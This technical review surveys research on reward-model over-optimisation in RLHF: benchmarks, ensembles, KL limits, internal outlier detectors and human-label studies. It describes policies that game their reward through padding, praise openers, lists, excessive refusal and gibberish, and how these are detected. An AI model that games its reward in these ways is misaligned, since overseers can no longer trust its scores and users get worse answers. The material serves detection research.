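Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated with its average result at 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data as their reward models averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the DPO policy.

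Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even if the reward model had a top score. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Their comparison uses the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so it leaves out any decline after the peak.

Other studies also find a weak link between benchmark accuracy and results after reinforcement learning. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of PPO policies (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The study used only four reward models. The p-value implies about 12 data points, presumably from four models on three kinds of task, and results from the same reward model aren't independent. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the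 RewardBench scores of top models and the results of training with them.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, but reward models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how much they were over-optimised. With a fixed budget for test data, adding responses per prompt was more useful than adding prompts.

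### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number for each response. Ignoring the KL penalty, each training step changes that number in proportion to

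probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them, and the policy hardly changes. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score on that prompt. In this invented example, reward model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while B wrongly puts nonsense above the weak response:

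| Response | Share of the policy's output | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.91 | 0.0 |
| Weak | 30% | 0.90 | −0.9 |
| Nonsense | Almost none | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Among the responses the policy produces, A's reward gaps are one ninetieth of B's. With the same small learning rate and no KL penalty, A needs about 90 times as much training for the same improvement. A KL penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. With β at 0.5, the best policy under A raises the odds of a good response over a weak one by only 4%, while the best policy under B multiplies them by 37.

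Developers usually rescale scores to a standard spread, but that doesn't help if most of the spread comes from responses the policy never writes, like the nonsense responses here.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as 1/(reward variance)^(1/3). This holds for both the proxy and the gold reward. In the example, A's variance is 8,100 times smaller than B's, so the lower bound on A's training time is about 20 times larger. The proof shows that the initial slope and the higher derivatives are both small, so the slope can't quickly steepen.

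Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases a policy did better when trained on a proxy with high variance than when trained on the ground-truth reward. Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's usual responses well and another's poorly. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when the policy and reward model had different base models.

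Slow training can look like resistance to exploitation. If training on near misses leads a reward model to give ordinary responses similar scores, the policy drifts less with each step and declines later, even if it would eventually exploit the same flaws. Policies trained with Adv-RM improved for longer before declining, but the researchers measured this in training steps, so slower drift could explain the result. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence would largely remove this problem, and best-of-N sampling avoids it altogether because it doesn't train the policy.

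### Measuring over-optimisation directly

Kim and colleagues measured over-optimisation directly, then looked for a benchmark that predicts it and takes little compute. They chose maths because an answer's correctness can serve as the gold reward, so they didn't need a gold model or human judgements that may conflict.

For each of 500 problems, the policy wrote 1,024 solutions. Kim and colleagues applied best-of-N with each reward model, recording the proxy and gold rewards of the chosen solutions. They fitted both sets of results with Gao's best-of-N formula, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence. If f is the fitted gold curve and g the proxy curve, the degree of over-optimisation is

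γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd

with both integrals running from zero to the largest d tested, which corresponds to 5.9 nats. If the two curves coincide, γ is zero. With correctness as the gold reward and a policy called MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the reward models ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. Kim and colleagues also calculated γ with the strongest reward model as the gold reward.

γ measures the gap between the proxy and gold reward curves, so it can be larger when the gold reward never falls than when it does. Suppose the proxy reward is d. If the gold reward is 0.5d, γ is 1 even though the gold reward never falls. If the gold reward is d(1 − 0.25d), it peaks at 4 nats and then declines, but γ is only 0.68.

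In practice, γ measures nearly the same thing as best-of-N accuracy. Across the 14 reward models, the published values of γ and the share of problems solved with best-of-64 have an r² of about 0.99. Both come from the same policy and problems. A high γ therefore shows that a reward model picks poor answers, but not whether it did so from the start or only under heavy optimisation.

Calculating γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs that need less computation. The table gives r² between γ and the score on some of these designs, for both policies in the study. The gold reward is correctness.

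| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 without preference training, as in RewardBench | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o in three styles | Correct one must beat all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
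| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Correct one must beat all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One from GPT-4o in three styles | One from GPT-4o in three styles, as in RM-Bench | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every correct one must beat every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

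Making the correct and incorrect solutions look alike helped, but the variety of mistakes mattered more. Rewriting one wrong solution in three styles tests only one mistake. Measured by semantic similarity, wrong solutions from different models were almost five times as diverse as such rewrites.

The strictest scoring rule worked best, probably because it resembles best-of-N. Under this rule, a reward model fails an item if it overrates even one wrong solution, and that solution would also win in best-of-N. The designs that predict γ well therefore give exploit responses several chances to appear, and similarity in style isn't enough to make a design predictive. The wrong solutions aren't close to the correct ones in quality either, since only correctness counts.

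### The warning about tuning to one measure

Kim and colleagues advise against designing a benchmark only to maximise its correlation with γ. Across their designs, the correlation with PPO results generally rose as the correlation with γ rose, but then fell. One design had an r² above 0.83 with PPO performance, while another, with an r² close to 0.9 with γ, had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO performance. They link this to Goodhart's law, arguing that best-of-N benefits from strict ranking while PPO needs a steady learning signal, so a benchmark tuned to best-of-N may suit only that method.

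The evidence for the warning is limited. Each policy's PPO results cover at most ten reward models, and with ten, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93. For MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the PPO results ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% of the 500 problems, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The apparent fall could easily be chance. The advice is still reasonable, because γ comes from best-of-N with one policy, and reinforcement learning can find responses that are not among that policy's first 1,024 attempts.

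In tests outside maths, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, the preferred design also did better than RewardBench and RM-Bench. In code, it had the strongest correlation of the three. In safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, but its r² was not statistically significant. RM-Bench's correlation in safety was strongly negative. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the language model that judged the responses.

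### What a correlation across reward models can show

A correlation helps developers discard weak reward models, especially for best-of-N. An individual failure is more directly useful because it reveals a flaw that a policy could exploit, such as scoring a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Passing a benchmark shows only that the reward model handled the mistakes it contains.

The correlation doesn't show that training on near misses would make a reward model harder to exploit, because reward models differ in many ways and a strong base model can improve both benchmark accuracy and the final policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better at maths than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and the choice of preference data had no clear effect. The two reward models with the lowest γ in Kim's study were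 also built on Qwen 2.5.

A correlation across reward models can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Two reward models use a weak base. The one trained on ordinary pairs scores 50% on near misses, and the one trained with added near misses scores 60%. The policy's gold reward peaks at 2 nats with either model. Two other models, trained in the same two ways on a strong base, score 70% and 80%, and the gold reward peaks at 8 nats with either. Across the four models, accuracy and the position of the peak have a correlation of 0.89, even though adding near misses did not delay the decline with either base.

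Conversely, a benchmark may miss a change that matters to the policy. When the counselling model was retrained, its test accuracy stayed the same, but its policy's behaviour partly changed.

Establishing cause requires comparing reward models that share a base model and amount of data and differ only in whether the data include near misses. Malik and colleagues came close to this in controlled experiments that varied the base model and the preference data separately. Combining two datasets raised average accuracy for every base model, but this did not test the effect of near misses. The comparison in reWordBench traces a change in the reward model through to the policy's outputs, but the change concerns robustness to rewording. A reward model can score paraphrases consistently and still overrate the same wrong answer in all of them.

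## How exploitation is measured during training

A benchmark contains only the mistakes its makers thought to include, so developers also monitor the training run. They save checkpoints of the policy, have each one answer the same prompts, and look for signs that the proxy reward is rising because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting enough human judgements at every checkpoint would take too long, so they rely on substitutes, which differ in cost and in the kinds of exploitation they miss.

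### An independent judge

The most direct check for over-optimisation is to have a judge other than the reward model compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's at each checkpoint. The developer plots the policy's win rate beside the average proxy reward. A rising proxy reward with a falling win rate indicates over-optimisation. The two measures have different scales, so comparing the directions of the curves makes more sense than subtracting one from the other.

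Language-model judges can favour a response because of its position. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had their judge compare each pair in both orders, drew eight verdicts per order and took the majority. This still leaves sampling noise. If the samples are independent, two win rates measured on 500 prompts per checkpoint must differ by about six points for the difference to be statistically significant. A slow decline can therefore continue for several checkpoints before anyone can be sure of it.

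The judge also needs to make different mistakes from the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges to evaluate policies trained with reinforcement learning. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. The other was PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen that data. PaLM-2's ratings showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the judge trained on the same data had missed part of the decline.

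A judge trained on separate comparisons may still miss some exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one for training and the other for measurement. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may have underestimated the exploitation.

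### KL divergence

Estimating KL divergence requires only each response's probability under the trained and starting policies, without a judge or labels. The usual estimate, the average log ratio of those probabilities, is noisy and can be negative, even though the true divergence is never negative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead uses half the average squared log ratio.

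The two estimates agree only when the policies are close. If the log ratio is normally distributed and the true divergence is K, the second estimate averages K + K²/2. That is 0.105 nats when K is 0.1, but 60 when K is 10. The same KL limit may therefore allow different amounts of true divergence in studies that use different estimates.

Even an exact divergence figure measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved, because better answers and more padding both raise it. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can also exploit them with almost no divergence.

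Developers can take a KL limit from an earlier run in which people judged the responses, but the limit applies only to similar reward models. If training the reward model on hard negatives delays the point at which response quality starts to fall, the old limit will stop the run too early. If it doesn't delay that point, a higher limit will let the policy get worse.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

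An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. If one member overrates a response by accident, the others probably don't, so a wide spread of scores can reveal the error. The usual measure of spread is

variance = average over members of (member's score − mean score)²

The ensemble members' scores need a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. One member might score two responses at 1.2 and 0.7 while another scores them at 5.2 and 4.7. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, yet the variance across members is 4 for each response. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty on the square of r(preferred) + r(rejected), which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

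Two studies from late 2023 shaped later work. The first, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on the five models' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

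In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats), using the ensemble's lowest score or applying a variance penalty did not lead to over-optimisation, but using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

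The study also tracked the variance in the five members' scores during PPO. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance nearly tripled with exact labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, but it grew by only about 20% under the variance penalty. That small rise doesn't prove that the responses were sound. The variance is no longer an independent check once the policy is trained to keep it low, because the policy can still move towards responses that all five members overrate.

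Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The training data were human preferences for two of the three tasks.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Their agreement also fell during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

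An ensemble whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-N summarisation with the largest reward models, the summaries it chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensemble, the larger reward model's score fell only when the ensemble's members were of the smallest size. The score fell more often with the other kinds of reward model.

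### Why every member can miss the same error

Each member's score can be divided into three parts:

member's score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The variance across ensemble members' scores depends only on their individual errors. Adding members averages out those errors but not the shared error, which is also present in the lowest score. Hard negatives could reduce the shared error because they change the data that every member learns from.

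Suppose three ensemble members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra hundred words, even though the extra words no longer improve the response. At 1,000 extra words, the mean score is 10 points too high, but the variance is only 0.67. If the variance is subtracted with a weight of 0.5, as in the first study's best-of-N experiments, the penalised score keeps rising until the response is 15,000 words longer, and the lowest of the three scores rises indefinitely.

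Eisenstein and colleagues think something similar happens in language models. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but understate it far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training the policy moves it towards responses far from that data.

Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three scoring layers on a shared base and reports less over-optimisation than with ordinary PPO. According to a survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), one comparison found that such scoring layers were less effective than ensemble members with their own low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the base model. This fits the idea that members need to differ internally.

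Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested ensembles on newer policies. GPT-4 compared each policy's replies to helpfulness prompts with those of a common opponent, a policy trained with the researchers' own reward model. The table shows how often the opponent won, so a lower figure means the method in that row did better.

| Training reward | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
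|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.5% | 75.5% | 71.1% | 40.5% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.2% | 40.3% | 34.8% | 37.3% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0% | 55.5% | 46.2% | 36.1% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.9% | 37.5% |

Every ensemble did better than the single reward model, but the best way of combining scores depended on the policy, and the cautious methods did not consistently beat the mean. These results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether disagreement between the reward models would have increased before quality fell. The correlations in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* suggest that disagreement would be a more reliable sign of a collapse into gibberish than of a gradual increase in padding.

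### Counting patterns in the text

Developers can also measure features of the responses, such as their length or how many contain a list. A short script can do this for every response in training, so the measurements take almost no compute and have little sampling noise.

The count of a feature in the policy's replies is easier to interpret beside the same count in the human preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so the data gave no sign that lists affected people's choices. After training against the reward model ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained a list. In summarisation, people preferred slightly longer summaries, but training doubled their length. It also doubled the length of the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source, which is a measure of copying.

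The same feature can move in opposite directions in different tasks. In a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A length monitor therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

A growing count doesn't prove exploitation, since longer answers may be more complete and instructions are often clearer as a list. Counting also finds only the patterns that somebody has thought of. Few developers would have thought to count "galactic", which Baldo and colleagues found in nearly every story. A simple script also can't detect a wrong boiling point in an answer written in the usual style.

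### Outliers inside the reward model

Exploitation may also be visible in how a reward model represents responses internally. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an information bottleneck, a stage that limits how much information about a response can reach the score. For each response, the model computes the mean and spread of a set of normal distributions, 128 of them in the best version. It draws one number from each and calculates the score from those numbers. Training minimises

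loss = Bradley–Terry loss + β × KL(distributions for the two responses ‖ standard normal)

The second term increases as the model passes on more information about a response, so training favours keeping only what helps predict people's choices. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the bias towards length. The bottleneck can't be relied on to remove every such bias, because training still favours keeping a misleading feature if it predicts the training labels.

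When the researchers plotted the 128 numbers for many responses, those that GPT-4 had labelled as over-optimised mostly lay far from the starting policy's responses. They turned this into a measure, the cluster separation index (CSI), in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's responses into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response from the starting policy.
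3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, which gives a CSI of 50. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 12, the CSI becomes 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 12 = 165, more than triple, although only a tenth of the responses changed. The CSI also depends on the number of responses, so comparing checkpoints requires the same number from each.

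In one run against an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared, and stayed high. That run used InfoRM only as a detector. The CSI stayed much lower in runs that trained against InfoRM itself, but in those runs InfoRM was both the detector and the source of the reward.

Miao and colleagues also propose stopping training when the latest change in the CSI, divided by the average of all earlier changes, exceeds 10. If the earlier changes averaged 2, a change of 25 would end the run. A CSI that rises by the same amount each time would not end it, because the ratio stays at 1.

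The method needs a reward model with a bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to over-optimised responses. The researchers acknowledge that the warning comes with some delay. They checked the pattern on 16 datasets, but GPT-4 labelled responses using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results don't show whether unfamiliar exploits also appear as outliers.

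The 2025 paper by Miao and colleagues replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the vector of the response's internal numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for the starting policy. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2.

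If the starting policy's numbers are normally distributed, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can calculate how unusual each response is. The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be as far away. With 128 numbers per response, the threshold is a distance of about 13.0, while a typical starting response is at about 11.3. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, should be about 1% at the start and rise with exploitation. The researchers found the same separation between hacked and normal responses in four language models and 15 datasets.

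Both measures can miss exploitation in which ordinary responses become too common. For example, a reply that begins with "Okay" is not an outlier, even if a thousand replies begin that way. The measures can also raise a false alarm when the policy learns to do something well that the starting policy never did.

### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward that a finished policy appears to follow, without needing the original reward model. They use the same log ratio of probabilities as DPO's implicit reward. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, this ratio equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt. If training has made one response five times as likely relative to another response to the same prompt, r/β is therefore higher for the first by log 5, or about 1.6. The reconstructed reward includes whatever faults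 the policy learned to exploit.

The method estimates the reward without calculating the probabilities. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained policy with four from the starting policy and trains a network R to identify the first:

P(response i came from the trained policy) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_5))

The starting policy's probabilities and the constant for the prompt appear in every term, so they cancel. The default version uses 50,000 such sets.

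Beigi and colleagues tested the reward reconstruction on policies trained against five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 throughout. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained on the reconstructed rewards did about as well as the original policies, winning 46% to 49% of the time.

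The next step is to divide the reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal state as a sum of a few features. Each part is the amount one feature adds to a response's score. The developer supplies a set of responses known to exploit the reward. A feature counts as exploiting if it raises the scores of those responses and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal.

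Suppose a reply scores 3.0, with 1.2 for accuracy, 0.5 for directness, 0.8 for restating the question and 0.5 for unnecessary caveats. If the last two features count as exploiting, the clean part is 1.7 and the exploiting part is 1.3.

Beigi and colleagues used the size of the exploiting part to detect individual exploited responses. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited response scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would give 0.50.

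| Kind of exploitation | Proxy reward | Simple rule, such as length | Exploiting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation of a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The simple rules did well only for length, which is consistent with the limits of counting patterns. The exploiting part did well in all three cases, but each time the researchers had given the method examples of the exploitation it was meant to detect. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated exploits. It also works only after training, when the developer has already paid for the run.

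Even a figure of 0.88 leaves many false alarms when exploitation is rare. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary responses catches about 65% of exploited ones. When 1% of responses are exploited, only about one in 16 flagged responses is exploited. The detector is more useful for tracking how the overall share of exploited responses changes. If that share rises from 1% to 20%, the share of responses flagged doubles from about 10.5% to 21%.

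### Which responses account for the gain

A rising average doesn't show which responses earned the extra proxy reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, check this by comparing the trained and starting policies' responses to each prompt. They use a stronger model, which they call the oracle, to decide whether a response is a case of reward hacking. From its verdicts they calculate two rates:

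- The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained policy's responses that the oracle labels as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses with a higher proxy reward than the starting policy's response to the same prompt.

Suppose the proxy reward rises on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and the oracle rejects 240 of those responses and 60 of the other 400. The oracle then rejects 40% of the responses whose proxy reward rose, compared with 30% of all responses, so the gains fall disproportionately on bad responses.

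Yao and colleagues trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The rewards came from automated rules or model-based checks, not from reward models trained on human preferences. In one safety task, the reward depended only on the form of the answer. For the smallest model, the oracle labelled 42.6% of responses as hacking, and average quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The newly rewarded rate exceeded the overall rate at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, but by less when the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

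Yao and colleagues conclude that training was creating new failures, but the measure doesn't establish this by itself because it doesn't account for whether the starting policy's response was already bad. If 200 of the 240 rejected responses in the example replaced equally bad ones, training created only 40 failures. Counting the cases where the oracle accepted the old response and rejected the new one would show whether training created new failures.

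The calculation would work equally well with a reward model learned from human comparisons, though this study didn't test one. It would also give developers exploit responses to train on, since each case is a response that gained proxy reward but that the oracle rejected. After retraining, a developer would need a different oracle to check the result, because the new reward model would have learned from the first oracle's mistakes. Yao and colleagues' oracle belonged to the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies, so they may share some faults.

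### One run with four measures

The invented run described earlier had five checkpoints, from step 0 to step 400. Its proxy reward rose from 0 to 2.3, while its gold reward peaked at step 200. Suppose the policy was learning to open its replies with praise for the question, as the padded answer about boiling water did. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gold rewards into the independent judge's win rates. The biased judge uses the same formula but adds 0.025 points for each percentage-point increase in praise.

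| Step | KL (nats) | Ensemble variance | Replies opening with praise | Independent judge's win rate | Biased judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.11 | 9% | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | 8 | 0.13 | 22% | 71% | 79% |
| 300 | 15 | 0.17 | 48% | 67% | 86% |
| 400 | 24 | 0.27 | 71% | 55% | 87% |
| Alarm rule | Above 12 | Twice the starting value | Three times the starting value | Six points below its best | Six points below its best |
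| First alarm | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 200 | Step 400 | None |

The praise count gives the first warning, at the best checkpoint and before quality has fallen, but only because someone chose to count praise. Without it, the first warning would come from KL divergence at step 300, and that warning depends on a limit taken from another run. The ensemble responds late because most of its members also reward praise.

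The win rate measured by the independent judge has already fallen by four points at step 300, but with 500 prompts a drop of that size could be chance. With 2,000 prompts, a drop of about three points would be statistically significant, so the decline would be detectable one checkpoint earlier.

With the biased judge, the proxy reward and the win rate both rise until the end of training, so the developer has no reason to stop. Testing on more prompts wouldn't help, because the error comes from the judge's bias, not the sample. The count would still rise, but the developer might dismiss that as a harmless change of style, since the win rate seems to show that the replies are improving. Discovering that they aren't would require human raters or a judge without the same bias toward praise.

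## Evidence from human labels and deployed assistants

A language-model judge can share the reward model's bias, so human judgement is the most trustworthy test of a policy. Baldo and colleagues, for example, trained a counselling reward model on psychologists' preferences but used language models to rate the policy. In three projects from 2020 to 2022, people compared the responses used to train the reward model and also judged the finished policy. None of the three was designed to test hard negatives, though their data include some. User approval was also part of both the reward and the test for a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

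### People judging summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, usually with one label per pair. To measure over-optimisation, the researchers trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. These comparisons showed the rise and fall in human preference described earlier.

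One heavily optimised policy was about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the project's two final policies. Summarising a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight published examples from this policy contain "???" and end with a plea that includes "pls". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

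The pleas may score well because of a pattern in the data. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many of their writers wanted advice, so a closing request for help may often have belonged in a good summary. The researchers tested for this kind of error by adding "What should I do?" to the original summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers aren't asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 75% of the time.

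Labellers made minimal edits to summaries to improve them. The same small reward model scored the edited version higher 79% of the time and the larger one did so 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. A reward model can therefore come close to human accuracy on small edits and still give a higher score to a summary with an irrelevant question added.

Even on the edits, the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the larger model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

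### Labels on the trained policy's own summaries

The final reward models were trained on many comparisons of similar summaries. The researchers' lists of training comparisons by source add up to about 47,000 for the reward model in the over-optimisation experiment and 65,000 for the final ones. Nearly half of the roughly 17,600 added comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, which had been trained against the earlier reward model.

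The researchers found that people disagreed most when both summaries came from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL), and such pairs are often close in quality. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs from the supervised policy and 60% (standard error 6 points) of pairs from the RL policy. If every pair in a group were equally close, the Bradley–Terry model would put the reward gap at about 1.5 for the supervised policy's pairs and 1.0 for the RL policy's. Each group actually mixes closer and wider gaps, but on average the RL policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

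About 8,700 of these pairs did not stop the final small reward model from favouring the added question. They may have weakened the bias, but the researchers don't report how the earlier reward model did on that test. The policies that wrote these summaries had drifted by only 4 to 19 nats. The listed training data includes no summaries from the policy at 250 nats, so the reward model was never trained on human labels marking that policy's summaries as bad.

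The researchers also tried leaving out labels the labellers were unsure about. These labels improved the reward model's accuracy less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than dropping them. This fits the theory that a label on a near miss carries some information, but less than a label on a clearer pair. However, the researchers chose between reward models by testing them only on confident labels, so a model that was better at close calls would have gained little credit for it.

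Taking the majority of three labels per pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The project still used one label for most pairs so that it could cover more pairs.

### Rankings of four to nine responses

OpenAI next applied the method to general instructions when it trained InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than collecting separate comparisons. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. The 33,000 training prompts therefore yielded at least 198,000 pairs, but these came from only 33,000 ranking tasks.

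Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs and trained the reward model on them, but it overfitted after a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so training could update the model's weights on the same text eight times. The team had found that reward models tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and shuffling caused that repetition within one pass.

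They solved this by averaging the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs in a ranking, so that the whole ranking contributes to one update. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and all 36 margins are calculated from those scores. This takes much less computation than scoring the responses again for every pair, and it greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. As in the rank-breaking analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the loss still treats every implied comparison as if it were a separate judgement.

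Averaging gives every ranking the same total weight, whether it has four responses or nine, but pairs of neighbouring responses make up half of all pairs in a ranking of four and only 22% in a ranking of nine. Neighbours in the longer ranking are probably closer in quality, however, and the Bradley–Terry loss has a larger gradient for close pairs.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a separate test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four. The models predicted those groups' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%, so they had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared.

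These comparisons are between finished policies, and most of the rankings covered responses from supervised policies rather than ones trained against a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, but the preference results don't show how much worse the policy would have become with further training. Labellers also prioritised helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so a policy that matched the training labels perfectly could still lose in that evaluation.

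### Separate reward models and weekly comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested over-optimisation more directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the comparisons, then trained the policy against one and measured its progress with the other.

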